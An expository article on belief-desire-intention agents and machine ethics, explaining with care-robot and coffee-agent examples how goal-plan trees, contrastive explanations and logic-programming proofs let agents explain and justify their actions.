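# Explainable logic-based agents and the trustworthiness of their ethical behaviour

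## What is a logic-based agent, and what would make one trustworthy?

A logic-based agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by drawing inferences from explicitly stated beliefs, goals and rules. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) reports that by the mid-1990s engineers had applied such agents to space-shuttle diagnosis, telecommunications networks and simulated air combat, and were testing one on live radar data at Sydney airport. The agents also interest researchers in machine ethics, a field that dates from the early 2000s and studies how to make machines behave ethically. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) points out that when a neural network acts autonomously, the reasons for its actions are often opaque, whereas a logic-based agent's reasons are written in its program, where a person can read them.

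### One decision, step by step

Suppose a robot helps an elderly man, Tom, who lives alone. It believes that it is eight o'clock, that Tom's morning tablet is due at eight, that the tablet is still in the dispenser, and that Tom is in the bedroom. Its one goal is that Tom take the tablet, and it has two plans for achieving this. It can carry the tablet to Tom or speak a reminder through a loudspeaker in the hall. It is also prohibited from entering the bathroom while Tom is in it.

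Rao and Georgeff use "belief" as a technical term for whatever component holds the agent's information about its surroundings. This may be a database, a set of logical expressions or a single variable. The term does not imply that the agent has an inner life.

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes a path from sensing to action that fits the robot's morning. A door sensor signals that Tom has gone into the bathroom. A belief revision function resolves the conflict with the robot's existing beliefs by replacing "Tom is in the bedroom" with "Tom is in the bathroom". Option generation then produces both plans. A filter discards the first, since carrying the tablet to Tom would now mean entering the bathroom. The robot adopts the loudspeaker plan, and the reminder sounds in the hall. In Rao and Georgeff's version of the cycle,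 the agent then drops any goals it has achieved or now believes are impossible. If the tablet is still in the dispenser ten minutes later and Tom has moved to the kitchen, the robot still has its goal and can again consider carrying the tablet to him.

The filter that Agiollo and Omicini describe tests whether an option is realistic and achievable, but not whether it is ethical. The robot's designer had to add the prohibition, and much of machine ethics is about how to add such rules well.

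A plan has parts of its own. Rao and Georgeff give each one a triggering event, a precondition that must hold before the plan can run, and a body of actions and subgoals. In a notation close to the one Fisher, Dennis and Webster use, the carrying plan might look like this:

```
Goal(tablet_taken) : Belief(tablet_due), Belief(tablet_in_dispenser)
    <- Action(fetch_tablet), Goal(beside_tom), Action(offer_tablet).
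```

In English, this means that if the agent's goal is for Tom to take the tablet, and it believes that the tablet is due and in the dispenser, it fetches the tablet, adopts the new goal of being beside Tom, and offers him the tablet once it is there.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The robot is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, the most common kind of logic-based agent. Its desires are the states of affairs it is to bring about, and its intentions are the plans it has committed itself to. The scheme comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people reason about what to do. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) writes, "We are planning creatures." He argues that people settle in advance on what they will do, sometimes choosing between equally attractive options, and that the settled plan then guides and coordinates their later actions in a way an ordinary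 desire does not. He therefore rejected the view, held by many philosophers, that an intention is just a suitable mixture of desires and beliefs.

Bratman uses consistency to show that intending differs from wanting. A man can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today while knowing that he cannot do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both. His intentions have to fit together into one plan that he could carry out in full if his beliefs were true. In his later book, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman treats intentions as elements of such plans, which are usually only partly filled in.

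Rao and Georgeff reached the same three-part scheme from an engineering problem. An air-traffic program has to work out a landing order while the wind keeps changing. If it recalculates at every change, it spends its time calculating, and conditions may change again before it finishes. If it calculates only once, it may pursue an order that has become impossible. Rao and Georgeff's solution stores the chosen course of action as a separate component, the intention, and limits how often the agent reconsiders it. In OASIS, the Sydney system, the sequencing agent kept to its landing order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or stopped believing that the next one could make its assigned time. It therefore kept the same order when the wind changed but every landing time was still achievable.

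A committed agent may act at noon on a choice it made at eleven, so an accurate explanation of the action has to refer to the beliefs the agent held at eleven, some of which it may since have dropped.

### How to read the rules

Later parts of the subject lean on logic programs, which are sets of rules in the form "Head holds if Body holds". In the Prolog-like notation that Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, uses, one of the robot's rules could be:

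```
remind(tom) :- tablet_due, not tablet_taken.
```

The head stands on the left, the body on the right, and the comma means "and". So: remind Tom if the tablet is due and he has not taken it. A rule with no body is a plain fact. A rule with no head is a constraint, and, as Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, explain, it rules out any outcome in which everything in the body holds together. The robot's prohibition fits that form:

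```
:- enter(bathroom), in_bathroom(tom).
```

*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) gave the standard reading of "not": the program may infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. The robot therefore treats "Tom has not taken the tablet" as established when it cannot prove that he has, even though it may have no evidence that he hasn't.

This reading relies on the closed-world assumption, that whatever the program does not know and cannot derive is false. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, in the section *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, illustrates it with an electrical system. The user reports only which switches are up, and the program concludes that all the others are down. This saves the user some reporting, and it is sound as long as the user reports every switch that is up. Under the opposite policy, the open-world assumption, the program concludes nothing from missing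 information. For Tom's robot, the closed-world assumption holds if the dispenser is his only source of tablets. If he has just swallowed a spare from his coat, the robot will remind him anyway. That mistake is fairly harmless, but it would be less so if the same inference allowed the robot to hand him another dose.

Negation as failure also lets a program withdraw conclusions. Suppose a rule says that a robot may enter a room if it has a task there and the room is not private. If the robot has a task in the study, the program concludes that it may enter. When someone adds the fact that the study is private, the program no longer draws that conclusion, although nobody has deleted anything. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic and rules of this kind defaults. Dyoub and colleagues consider defaults the right tool for ethics because ethical rules normally tolerate exceptions. Statutes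 are similar in that they attach conditions to conclusions. Kowalski's *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* uses a provision under which, subject to other provisions, a minister may deprive someone of British citizenship if satisfied of certain things.

Sometimes the rules leave a matter open. Suppose that under one rule the robot vacuums if it does not cook, and under another it cooks if it does not vacuum. Two coherent sets of conclusions fit these rules, one with vacuuming and one with cooking, and each is an *answer set*. Some programs have exactly one answer set, and others have none, such as a program whose only rule is that the robot cooks if it does not cook.

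Rules of this kind describe a situation at a moment. To state how an agent must behave over time, researchers use temporal logic, most often the linear variety that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* entry, Pnueli proposed in 1977. It treats time as a sequence of states, one after another. "Always p" is true if p holds in every state from now on, "eventually p" if it holds in at least one, and "never p" if it holds in none. Two requirements on the robot would be:

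- Never: the robot is in the bathroom while Tom is in it.
- Always: if a tablet is due, then eventually the robot reminds Tom.

The first is a safety property, which guarantees that "nothing bad ever happens", and the second is a liveness property, which guarantees that something good eventually does. Stephan Merz, in *An introduction to model checking* (2008), gives the example of a lift, which must never move beyond the top or bottom floor and must eventually answer every call. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a reminder that came months later would satisfy it. In methods for agents to check themselves as they run, Costantini attaches an interval to each operator, so that a designer can require the reminder to come between one numbered state and another.

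### Trustworthy, and trusted

Costantini defines trustworthy agents as ones that people can rely on to do what is expected of them and that show no unwanted behaviour. An agent can meet one of these requirements without the other. A robot that sits in its charging dock all day does nothing unwanted, but people can't rely on it to do what they expect. If it brings Tom his tablet every morning by following him into the bathroom, it is reliable but still behaves in a way he doesn't want. Costantini also asks that agents not devise new behaviour that conflicts with their specification "or however with the user's expectations". The specification is a formal document that a checker can work from, but the person who wrote it may never have been told what Tom expects.

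An agent's trustworthiness depends on its conduct, not on whether people trust it. A user may unplug a faultless robot, or rely on a bad one because it has a pleasant voice. Costantini expects that users would, rationally, place more trust in systems that give intelligible explanations. Dyoub and colleagues go further and hold that even verified ethical behaviour is not enough to establish *justified* trust, and that the agent must also be able to explain its decisions. That is plausible, since a user who has seen neither the proof nor the agent's reasons has little to base trust on. But it concerns what would justify trust, and whether explanations actually lead people to trust the right agents is an empirical question.

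Dyoub and colleagues want agents to explain their actions and justify their decisions, and it helps to distinguish the two. An explanation is an account of what led the agent to act as it did. The robot used the loudspeaker because the tablet was due, Tom was in the bathroom and the carrying plan would have broken a prohibition. A justification is an account of why the act was right or permitted under stated norms. Here, reminding Tom serves his health, and doing it from the hall respects his privacy. The two often overlap, as in this case, but they can differ when the rules are bad. If the designer had left out the prohibition, the robot could explain completely and truthfully why it walked in on Tom, but that would not excuse the act. Conversely, an act may be permissible under the norms even though the agent never consulted them and did the right thing by luck.

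In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in *Philosophy Now*, the philosopher James Moor separates implicit ethical agents, which have some automatic ethical reactions to given situations, from explicit ones, which act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". For Moor, an explicit agent has general principles that it interprets to fit the case. Tom's robot as described so far is implicitly ethical, because its designer decided that bathrooms are private and the robot never weighs the point. If Tom fell in the bathroom and called out, this robot would stay in the hall, whereas an explicitly ethical one could weigh his privacy against his safety and go in.

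That example makes the explicit agent look better, but in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik generally prefer implicit agents. Engineers can evaluate an implicit agent's moral choices during development and then give assurances about what it will do. Dennis and Slavkovik think explicit ethical reasoning is the only option when the agent's surroundings are too unpredictable or too complex for that. A home with an elderly man in it is arguably such an environment.

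### Explainable "by design (or almost)"

The field's central claim is that logical agents start with an advantage in meeting these requirements. Costantini calls them transparent and explainable "by design" "(or almost)", because logical proofs are easy to turn into explanations in natural language. If the robot derived `remind(tom)` from the rule above, the derivation shows that it did so because the tablet was due and there was no record that Tom had taken it. No second program is needed to infer the reason.

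Costantini writes, however, that transparency "is not guaranteed by default" and comes from careful design. One difficulty is that many working agents do not choose their actions by logical proof. Rao and Georgeff ruled out using a general theorem prover to run their agents because its reasoning time has no upper limit, and an agent in a changing world has to act. Their practical system keeps only simple beliefs about the present state of the world, a library of ready-made plans, and a stack of the plans in progress. Rao (1996) noted that the implemented systems of the time tended to treat beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures rather than as operators in a logic. Such a system can keep a good record of which plan it chose and which conditions held, but that record does not prove that the choice was correct.

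Even a flawless proof doesn't help if its premises are false. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe an agent's beliefs as "probably incomplete, possibly incorrect", so they guarantee only the agent's decisions, not their effects in the world. The robot's belief that Tom is in the bathroom comes from a door sensor, and no logical rule covers what happens inside the sensor. An explanation of an agent's act can therefore go back only as far as its beliefs. Dennis and Slavkovik find that work throughout machine ethics assumes, usually without saying so, that complex and sometimes highly nuanced information will be available to the part of the system that reasons about ethics.

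Reasons can also be lost before the agent runs, when its designers write its plans. The aircraft agents in OASIS could in principle have met a landing time in many ways, including flying low at full speed, but their designers wrote plans only for the trajectories that used least fuel. Such an agent can report which trajectory it picked, but not that it avoided the others to save fuel, because the designers did that reasoning and the program contains only the resulting plans. The same could happen to Tom's robot. If its designer deletes the prohibition and adds "Tom is not in the bathroom" to the precondition of the carrying plan, the robot will behave exactly as before, but if asked why it stayed in the hall, it could answer only that the plan did not apply.

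## How does an agent with beliefs and goals explain what it did?

A designer who writes only finished plans into an agent leaves out the reasoning that produced them. But the plans still show which goal each action serves, what alternatives the agent had, and what had to be true for it to take one of them. Methods for explaining BDI agents find an action's place among these plans and collect the goals, beliefs and preferences that led the agent to it.

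### Goal-plan trees

Engineers write BDI agents in several programming languages, so researchers first represent an agent's plans in a common form, the goal-plan tree. The agent's main goal is at the top, its subgoals branch out below, and actions are at the ends of the branches. Plans and actions may have preconditions. An action may also have a postcondition, which holds once the agent has performed the action. Each goal has a type, which determines what the agent does with the goal's children, the items directly beneath it.

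*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses five types of node. The agent does every child of an *all* node in any order, and every child of a *seq* node in a fixed order. At the other three types, it does only one child. At a *one* node, it can choose any child whose condition holds. At a *sone* node, it checks the children in a set order and takes the first whose condition holds. The children of an *xone* node have mutually exclusive conditions, so at most one is available at a time.

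Winikoff illustrates the method with a scenario from an earlier paper by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, *Why Bad Coffee?* An agent at a university wants coffee. The kitchen has free but poor coffee, from a machine that needs a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann, who works nearby, has a machine in her office that makes decent coffee from pods, but she has to be in. A shop a few buildings away sells good coffee for money. As a tree:

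```
getCoffee (one)
├─ getKitchenCoffee (seq)      if staffCardAvailable
│   ├─ getStaffCard (one)
│   │   ├─ getOwnCard          if ownCard
│   │   └─ getOthersCard       if colleagueAvailable
│   ├─ goto(kitchen)
│   └─ getCoffee(kitchen)
├─ getOfficeCoffee (seq)       if AnnInOffice
│   ├─ goto(office)
│   ├─ getPod
│   └─ getCoffee(office)
└─ getShopCoffee (seq)         if haveMoney
    ├─ goto(shop)
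    ├─ pay(shop)
    └─ getCoffee(shop)
```

The agent fetches its own card, walks to the kitchen and gets coffee there. It could have borrowed a colleague's card, and it had money to buy coffee at the shop, but Ann was out. Someone asks why it fetched its own card.

### A fixed number of steps up the tree

Early methods explained a BDI agent's actions with a fixed pattern. In *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, Harbers, Broekens and colleagues were working on training games in which software plays characters such as the other members of a ship's firefighting crew, and they wanted trainees to learn why those characters acted as they did. They labelled the candidate reasons by their distance from the action. G+1 is the goal directly above the action, and G+2 is the goal above that. B+1 and B+2 are the beliefs at the same two levels, and Gnext is the goal or action that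 comes next. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues tried three such patterns (nearest goal, enabling belief, next step) on an agent that cooks pancakes.

For the coffee tree, G+1 gives the poor explanation that the agent fetched its card because it wanted a staff card. Harbers and colleagues had noticed the same problem with a character that explained cycling to the shop by saying it wanted to go to the shop. For actions under a *one* node, they skipped to G+2 and added B+1. The coffee agent would then explain that it fetched its card because it had one of its own and wanted kitchen coffee.

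That answer is decent and about as long as the ones people give. When Harbers and colleagues asked eight navy instructors to explain the actions of characters in a firefighting scenario, the instructors wrote 88 explanations, 62 with a single belief or goal and 26 with two. A later survey by Winikoff and Sidorenko, *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, found evidence that one factor is too few. But these patterns include only what lies on the branch the agent took, or what comes next on it. They miss Ann's absence, which is part of the reason the agent was fetching a card at all. They also leave out preferences, so they cannot explain why the agent chose one of two available cards over the other.

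### Six reasons for fetching a card

Winikoff and colleagues replaced the patterns with a function that works on a tree of any shape. It takes a tree, a record of what the agent did and the action to be explained, and returns every factor that bears on the action, however far up the tree it is. Their algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the size of its input.

The kinds of factor come from the psychologist Bertram Malle, who studied how people explain their own deliberate acts. Malle found three kinds of reason: desires, beliefs, and "valuings", which express a liking or disliking for an action or its outcome. For the agent, a valuing is a preference for one option over another.

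Winikoff's 2026 version of the function collects the three kinds as follows.

**Desires** are the goals above the action, except any goal at which the agent had to choose between options. "I want coffee" adds little once the answer contains "I want kitchen coffee", because the chosen option already implies the goal it serves.

The beliefs in the agent's explanation come from three sources. The first is the preconditions of the action and of everything the agent did beforehand, except those that an earlier step in the same sequence brought about. For example, using the kitchen machine requires the agent to be in the kitchen, but the explanation leaves out that belief because walking there was part of the plan. The second source is the condition on the action and on each goal above it. The third is the failed condition of any option that the agent could not take at a choice along the way.

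**Valuings.** Wherever the agent chose an option at a *one* node, the other available options count as less preferred.

For the question about the card, with D, B and V for the three kinds, this yields six factors:

| Factor | In English | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| D: getKitchenCoffee | I wanted kitchen coffee | The one goal above the action that is not a choice |
| B: ownCard | I had a card of my own | The action's own precondition |
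| B: staffCardAvailable | A staff card was available | The condition on getKitchenCoffee |
| B: not AnnInOffice | Ann was not in her office | The failed condition of getOfficeCoffee |
| V: getOthersCard < getOwnCard | I preferred my own card to a colleague's | The choice at getStaffCard |
| V: getShopCoffee < getKitchenCoffee | I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | The choice at getCoffee |

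Having its own card is both the precondition of the action and the condition on that option, but it appears only once in the answer, which is a set.

The other choice nodes, *sone* and *xone*, need slightly different explanations. At a *sone* node the agent takes the first option that works, so only the failures of earlier options help explain the choice. At an *xone* node the other options' failures add nothing to the explanation, because at most one option's condition can hold. Neither node produces valuings, since the agent had no free choice between available options.

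Winikoff and colleagues' original function also included two kinds of factor that the 2026 version leaves out. One is preparation, as in "I needed to pay the shop in order to get the coffee". The other is failure, so if the agent sets out for Ann's office, finds that she has just left for a meeting and goes to the shop instead, the answer includes the failed attempt to get pod coffee.

Winikoff credits Harbers, Broekens and their co-authors with the earlier mechanism, but says it lacked a general algorithm and a link to the evidence on how people explain themselves. The second criticism seems a little harsh, since Harbers and colleagues do discuss Malle's earlier work. However, they took only beliefs and goals from it, and the valuings are new in Winikoff's work.

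### "Instead of what?"

Six factors make a long explanation about a card, and most of them answer questions that the person was probably not asking. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes Hilton's remark that every "why" has an unspoken "rather than" in it. We explain why something happened in this case and not in some other case we had in mind, and that other case determines which facts are relevant.

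Winikoff's 2026 extension uses this. In the question "why did you do X instead of F?", F is the *foil*, the alternative the asker has in mind. The function still explains X, but it leaves out whatever does not help to explain why the agent did X and not F.

Suppose the person asks, "Why did you fetch your own card instead of a colleague's?" The filter first finds the lowest goal above both actions, getStaffCard, where the agent chose between them. It then removes factors from above that goal, but can keep those from the goal itself and from the branch between it and the action.

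The desire for kitchen coffee drops out, because the agent would have had the same desire with a borrowed card. So does the availability of a staff card, which is the condition on that same desire. Ann's absence and the preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee also go. They belong to the choice at the top of the tree, which the agent had to make before the question of whose card to use could arise. Two factors remain:

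```
{ B: ownCard,  V: getOthersCard < getOwnCard }
```

The agent had its own card, and it preferred using that to borrowing one.

The filter also drops the preconditions of anything the agent did before X. Winikoff justifies this using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. Someone who asks about X implies that X was the first thing to surprise them, because otherwise they would have asked about an earlier step.

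An explicit foil can remove factors from the full answer but never add any, and how many it removes depends on the foil. If the person had asked, "Why did you fetch your card instead of going to the shop?", the two actions would meet only at the top of the tree, so all six factors would remain under Winikoff's definition. At least two of them are irrelevant, since neither Ann's absence nor the agent's feelings about borrowed cards explains why it avoided the shop. The filter is more exact at a *sone* node, where it ignores any option ordered before the foil. If the agent always tried Ann's office first, the shop second and the kitchen last, and had no money that day, the answer to "why not the shop?" would include the lack of money and omit Ann.

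Often people leave the foil unstated. Winikoff's method then works out the answer for every foil the person might have meant and merges them, so that a factor disappears only if it is irrelevant to all of them:

```
answer(X instead of ?) = union of answer(X instead of f), for every valid foil f of X
```

Intuitively, a valid foil F is something the agent did not do but could have done in place of X. Checking that directly would mean exploring the agent's possible runs, so Winikoff tests the shape of the tree instead. The lowest goal above both X and F must be a choice, and each must be a possible first action in its own branch of that choice.

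Fetching the card has three valid foils by this test: getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Taking a pod from Ann's office is not a valid foil, because the agent would have to walk there first. Walking to the kitchen is not valid either, because it is part of the same sequence as fetching the card, not an alternative to it. Going to Ann's office is still a valid foil even though she was out, which seems right, as the person asking may not know that.

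The merged answer for these three foils contains all six factors again, because one of the foils is the shop. In this example, the answer is therefore shorter only if the person names the foil. Walking to the kitchen has no valid foils of its own, because the agent already made its choice when it fetched a card. A person who missed that step and asked only "why did you go to the kitchen?" would, on a literal reading of the definition, get an empty answer. A working system would presumably give the full answer instead.

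### How much shorter the answers get

Contrastive answers are no longer than full ones, because the filter only removes factors. Winikoff ran an experiment to find out how much shorter they are. A program generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, at most five levels and two to five children per goal. These settings come from the tree of the pancake-making agent, which has 22 nodes, 14 of them actions. For each action in each tree, the program made up a run in which the agent performed that action, with conditions set to make it possible. It then counted the factors in the full answer and in the contrastive answer for every valid foil.

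Full answers with few factors could not be shortened much. But once the full answer exceeded about ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same size, no matter how long the full answer became. Contrastive answers were also substantially shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics problem.

The coffee tree suggests why this happens. A full answer includes factors from each level above the action and from each earlier step, so it grows with the tree. The contrastive answer depends on what lies between the action and the fork, and many forks are close to the action.

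The result holds for foils that someone has stated. The experiment did not measure the merged answers, which can be as long as the full ones, and it left out actions that have no valid foil. It also counted factors rather than measuring how well people understand the answer. Winikoff's separate test with human subjects gave mixed results.

### What the answers depend on

An explanation has to cite the beliefs the agent held when it chose, so Winikoff's factors carry time tags, and the function has to look up whether each condition held when the agent reached that point in the tree. This lookup requires a log. In *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) attach to each agent a logger that records what the agent perceives, every change to its beliefs, the plans it selects and the actions it performs.

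With such a log, an explanation can include the moment when an alternative became impossible. Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* compares its method with Winikoff's on a household robot that orders beer online instead of taking one from the fridge. They report that Winikoff's filter reduces four factors to one, the lack of beer in the fridge. Ex-Plan finds the same missing condition and also returns the log entry in which the robot dropped its belief that the fridge contained beer.

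Davies and Esfandiari point out that such logs can miss changes in beliefs that an agent derives from rules. If a robot uses a rule about who is in a room to conclude that the room is private, the log may show people coming and going but not the conclusion that kept the robot out. The programmer would have to record the rule's results as well.

The tree used for the explanation also has to be the one that drives the agent. Harbers and colleagues showed that two trees can produce identical behaviour but different explanations. In the coffee example, a programmer could remove the getStaffCard goal and give the agent four options at the top of the tree: kitchen coffee with its own card, kitchen coffee with a colleague's, office coffee and shop coffee. The agent could still behave exactly as before. But the choice between the two cards would now be at the top of the tree, so the answer to "why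 your own card instead of a colleague's?" would grow from two factors to five, again including Ann and the shop.

Harbers and colleagues even recommend adding beliefs that the agent always holds, which never affect what it does but give trainees useful background. That makes sense in a training game, where the aim is to teach. In an accident inquiry it would be a problem, because the explanation would include reasons that made no difference to the agent's choice. This risk is greater when engineers draw up a tree afterwards for a program that works in some other way. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) note in their review, *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, that after-the-fact explanations need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision.

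The valuings deserve the most suspicion. In the 2026 method, "I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee" means only that the shop was available and the agent did not go there. The function infers the preference from the choice and then uses it to explain that choice. The answer would be the same if the program took the first workable plan in its file. Davies and Esfandiari's method also cannot always determine why the agent chose one of several available plans, unless the log records how the agent selects plans, for instance by order or by priority.

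The original method has a remedy that Winikoff says would be easy to add to the new one. The designer labels each option with its *value effects*, which for coffee are quality, cost and distance, and ranks these effects by importance. An agent that went to the shop can then explain that it values quality most and that the shop has the best coffee. One that chose the kitchen can explain that the coffee there was worse but cheaper and closer. This is an improvement, although it leaves the ranking itself unexplained. The idea of choosing plans by value comes from *No Pizza for You*, by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, who had moral decisions in mind and wanted agents to explain them by the moral values involved.

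In the version where the designer of Tom's robot built the bathroom prohibition into the precondition of the carrying plan, the robot could now explain why it used the loudspeaker instead of carrying the tablet to Tom by saying that he was in the bathroom. This is a little better than replying that the plan did not apply. The robot still could not mention Tom's privacy, and value effects would not help, because valuings compare only options that were available. For the robot to cite privacy, the designer would have to leave the carrying plan available while Tom is in the bathroom and give the robot a preference against using it, which, unlike a prohibition, could be outweighed.

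## How is a logical proof turned into an explanation or a justification?

A goal-plan tree contains an agent's norms only if the designer wrote them into the plans. A designer can instead write the norms as rules of a logic program and have the agent prove that an action is permitted before taking it. The proof then lists the norms and facts that the permission depends on.

### A proof and a failed proof

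Suppose Tom has a wound on his arm. The robot could change the dressing, which would hurt him, or send a photo of the wound to his daughter, which would expose something private. Tom has agreed to the first, and nobody has asked him about the second. The designer's principle is that an action is permitted unless it harms someone who has not consented:

```
permitted(A) :- possible(A), not forbidden(A).
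forbidden(A) :- harms(A, P), not consented(P, A).
harms(A, P)  :- painful(A, P).
harms(A, P)  :- exposes(A, P).
```

Here `A` stands for any action and `P` for any person. The robot also has five facts:

```
possible(change_dressing).        possible(send_photo).
painful(change_dressing, tom).    exposes(send_photo, tom).
consented(tom, change_dressing).
```

To answer "why is changing the dressing permitted?", the robot finds a rule whose head matches the question and tries to prove each condition in its body:

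```
permitted(change_dressing)                    proved
├─ possible(change_dressing)                  a fact
└─ not forbidden(change_dressing)             holds, because this proof fails:
    forbidden(change_dressing)
    ├─ harms(change_dressing, tom)            proved, since it is painful
    └─ not consented(tom, change_dressing)    fails: Tom has consented
```

In plain English, the robot may change the dressing because it can and nothing forbids it. Changing the dressing hurts Tom, but he has agreed to it.

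For "why not send the photo?", the same search breaks down:

```
permitted(send_photo)                         not proved
├─ possible(send_photo)                       a fact
└─ not forbidden(send_photo)                  fails, because this proof succeeds:
    forbidden(send_photo)
    ├─ harms(send_photo, tom)                 proved, since it exposes him
    └─ not consented(tom, send_photo)         holds: no record of consent
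```

The robot may not send the photo, because that would expose Tom and there is no record that he has agreed.

One successful proof is enough to answer a "why" question, but answering a "why not" question requires showing that every possible proof fails. The answer about the photo is short because only one rule grants permission. If the designer had written ten such rules, the answer would have to show where each one failed.

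Both answers rely on the closed-world assumption, and some missing facts are more harmful than others. If Tom agreed to the photo but nobody recorded it, the robot merely withholds a photo it could have sent. If nobody recorded that changing the dressing is painful, the robot finds no harm and proves that it may change the dressing even without Tom's agreement.

If the robot acts only after such a proof, the proof tree is part of the explanation of what it did. Because the tree contains the norms, it also justifies the action under them. It does not show why the robot chose this permitted action over another, or that the norms are good.

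### When the rules allow more than one answer

In answer set programming, a program called a solver takes a set of rules and computes its answer sets. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of explaining the results with a donkey from the Bremen Town Musicians. The manager sells the donkey if it is old and not a musician, and the donkey is a musician if the manager does not sell it. The donkey is 25, and any donkey over ten counts as old.

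These rules have two answer sets. In one the manager sells the donkey, and in the other it is a musician. Suppose the solver returns the first, and someone asks why the manager sells the donkey. The answer is that it is old and not a musician. But it is not a musician only because the manager sells it, so the reasons go round in a circle. Three explanation tools handle the circle differently:

| Tool | Reasons it gives for the sale |
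|---|---|
| s(CASP) | The donkey is old, and there is no evidence that it is a musician, on the assumption that the manager sells it |
| xASP2 | The donkey is old, and the tool assumes that it is not a musician |
| xclingo | The donkey is old |

The first two answers at least show where the reasoning depends on an assumption. xASP2 is also designed to make as few such assumptions as possible (Alviano, 2023, *Explanations for Answer Set Programming*). But none of the three explains why the solver returned one answer set rather than the other, because the rules favour neither. If a robot's rules had one answer set in which it carries the tablet and another in which it speaks a reminder, the robot could explain each action within its own answer set, but it could not explain from the rules why it acted on one answer set rather than the other.

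Contrastive questions are easier to answer when a rule does decide the outcome. Suppose the manager adds a constraint that no donkey over 21 may be a musician, which leaves only the sale. To answer "why sold and not a musician?", a method that Eiter and colleagues describe looks for a program in which the donkey is a musician and which is as similar as possible to the original. It then reports the difference between the two programs, which here is the new constraint.

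Even a program with a single answer set can have too many proofs to show. In *Model Explanation via Support Graphs*, Cabalar and Muñiz (2023) give the example of a row of hills, each with a firing squad made up of a captain and two riflemen. When a captain signals, both riflemen fire, and the next captain signals on hearing a shot from either. Since either rifleman's shot is enough to explain the next signal, the number of explanations doubles at every hill. With ten hills, the program has one answer set with 31 conclusions, and 1,024 explanations of it.

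### Working backwards from the question

Most solvers replace each variable with every value it could take and then search for conclusions that satisfy all the rules together. This gives conclusions without their derivations, so most explanation tools have to reconstruct the reasoning afterwards. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) uses s(CASP) to generate justifications. s(CASP) instead works backwards from a question, much as Tom's robot did above, and the path of its successful proof is the justification.

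Its main addition is a way to prove negative conditions. For each set of rules, s(CASP) generates *dual rules*, which state when the conclusion does not hold. It treats the rules for `forbidden` as a complete list of the ways in which an action can be forbidden, and then negates the list. An action is therefore not forbidden if every person is either unharmed by it or has consented to it. In wording close to the tool's own, the answer about the dressing would be:

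```
changing the dressing is permitted, because
    changing the dressing is possible, and
    there is no evidence that changing the dressing is forbidden, because
        for anyone other than Tom, there is no evidence of harm, and
        Tom has consented.
```

Arias and colleagues tested s(CASP) on a program that advises on chronic heart failure and encodes nearly 80 pages of rules. Its justification for choosing ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drugs, cites the stage of the patient's disease and a measurement of heart function. It also states that there is no evidence that the patient is pregnant or has a history of angioedema, a kind of swelling. These negative conditions are useful because a doctor can check them.

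The phrase "there is no evidence" means only that the program could not derive the fact, so it may mislead a reader who thinks someone looked for evidence. s(CASP) also has an explicit negation, which holds only if the program contains evidence that something is false. A designer worried about giving Tom a second tablet could use it to require a record that he has not taken the first, rather than rely on the lack of a record that he has.

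s(CASP) shortens its answers in several ways. It includes only conclusions that the question depends on, and replaces a repeated proof with the words "justified above". Programmers can also choose among three levels of detail. When several proofs exist, it gives them one at a time, and the user need not ask for more than the first. That makes for a short answer, but it may leave out something important. If the photo also showed Tom's nurse, who had not agreed either, an answer that mentioned only Tom would suggest that his consent was all the robot needed.

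### Explanations made from labels

xclingo adds explanations to a standard solver, clingo. Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz (2020), in *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming*, have the programmer attach a sentence to each rule or conclusion that matters. The tool traces the rules that support a conclusion, prints the sentences as a tree and skips any step without one. In their example, an agent closes a switch but the bulb stays dark. The program has three answer sets, one with a power surge, one with a broken bulb and one with both. In the first, xclingo explains that the relay is not working because it has been damaged, and that this happened because of a surge, which it labels as a hypothesis.

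xclingo deliberately leaves out negative conditions. If the light has been off for twenty time steps, a full explanation would have to list every action that could have turned it on at each step and did not happen. For a circuit, leaving all that out makes sense. For the robot's permission rule it would be a serious loss, because the answer would be that changing the dressing is permitted because it is possible. Everything about harm and consent is in the condition that xclingo omits. Arias and colleagues found the same problem with the heart-failure adviser, where xclingo's explanation did not mention the contraindications.

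Explicit negation avoids this, and *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) used it in an experiment on simplifying xclingo's output. The experiment tested removing details that made no difference across a given set of cases, and clustering details that led to the same result, such as grouping two habitats as "water or mud". The 99 participants read explained examples of how to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti, then classified new ones without help. Those who saw clustered explanations were more accurate than those who saw the full ones. Removing details had no significant effect on accuracy, but combining it with clustering made people faster.

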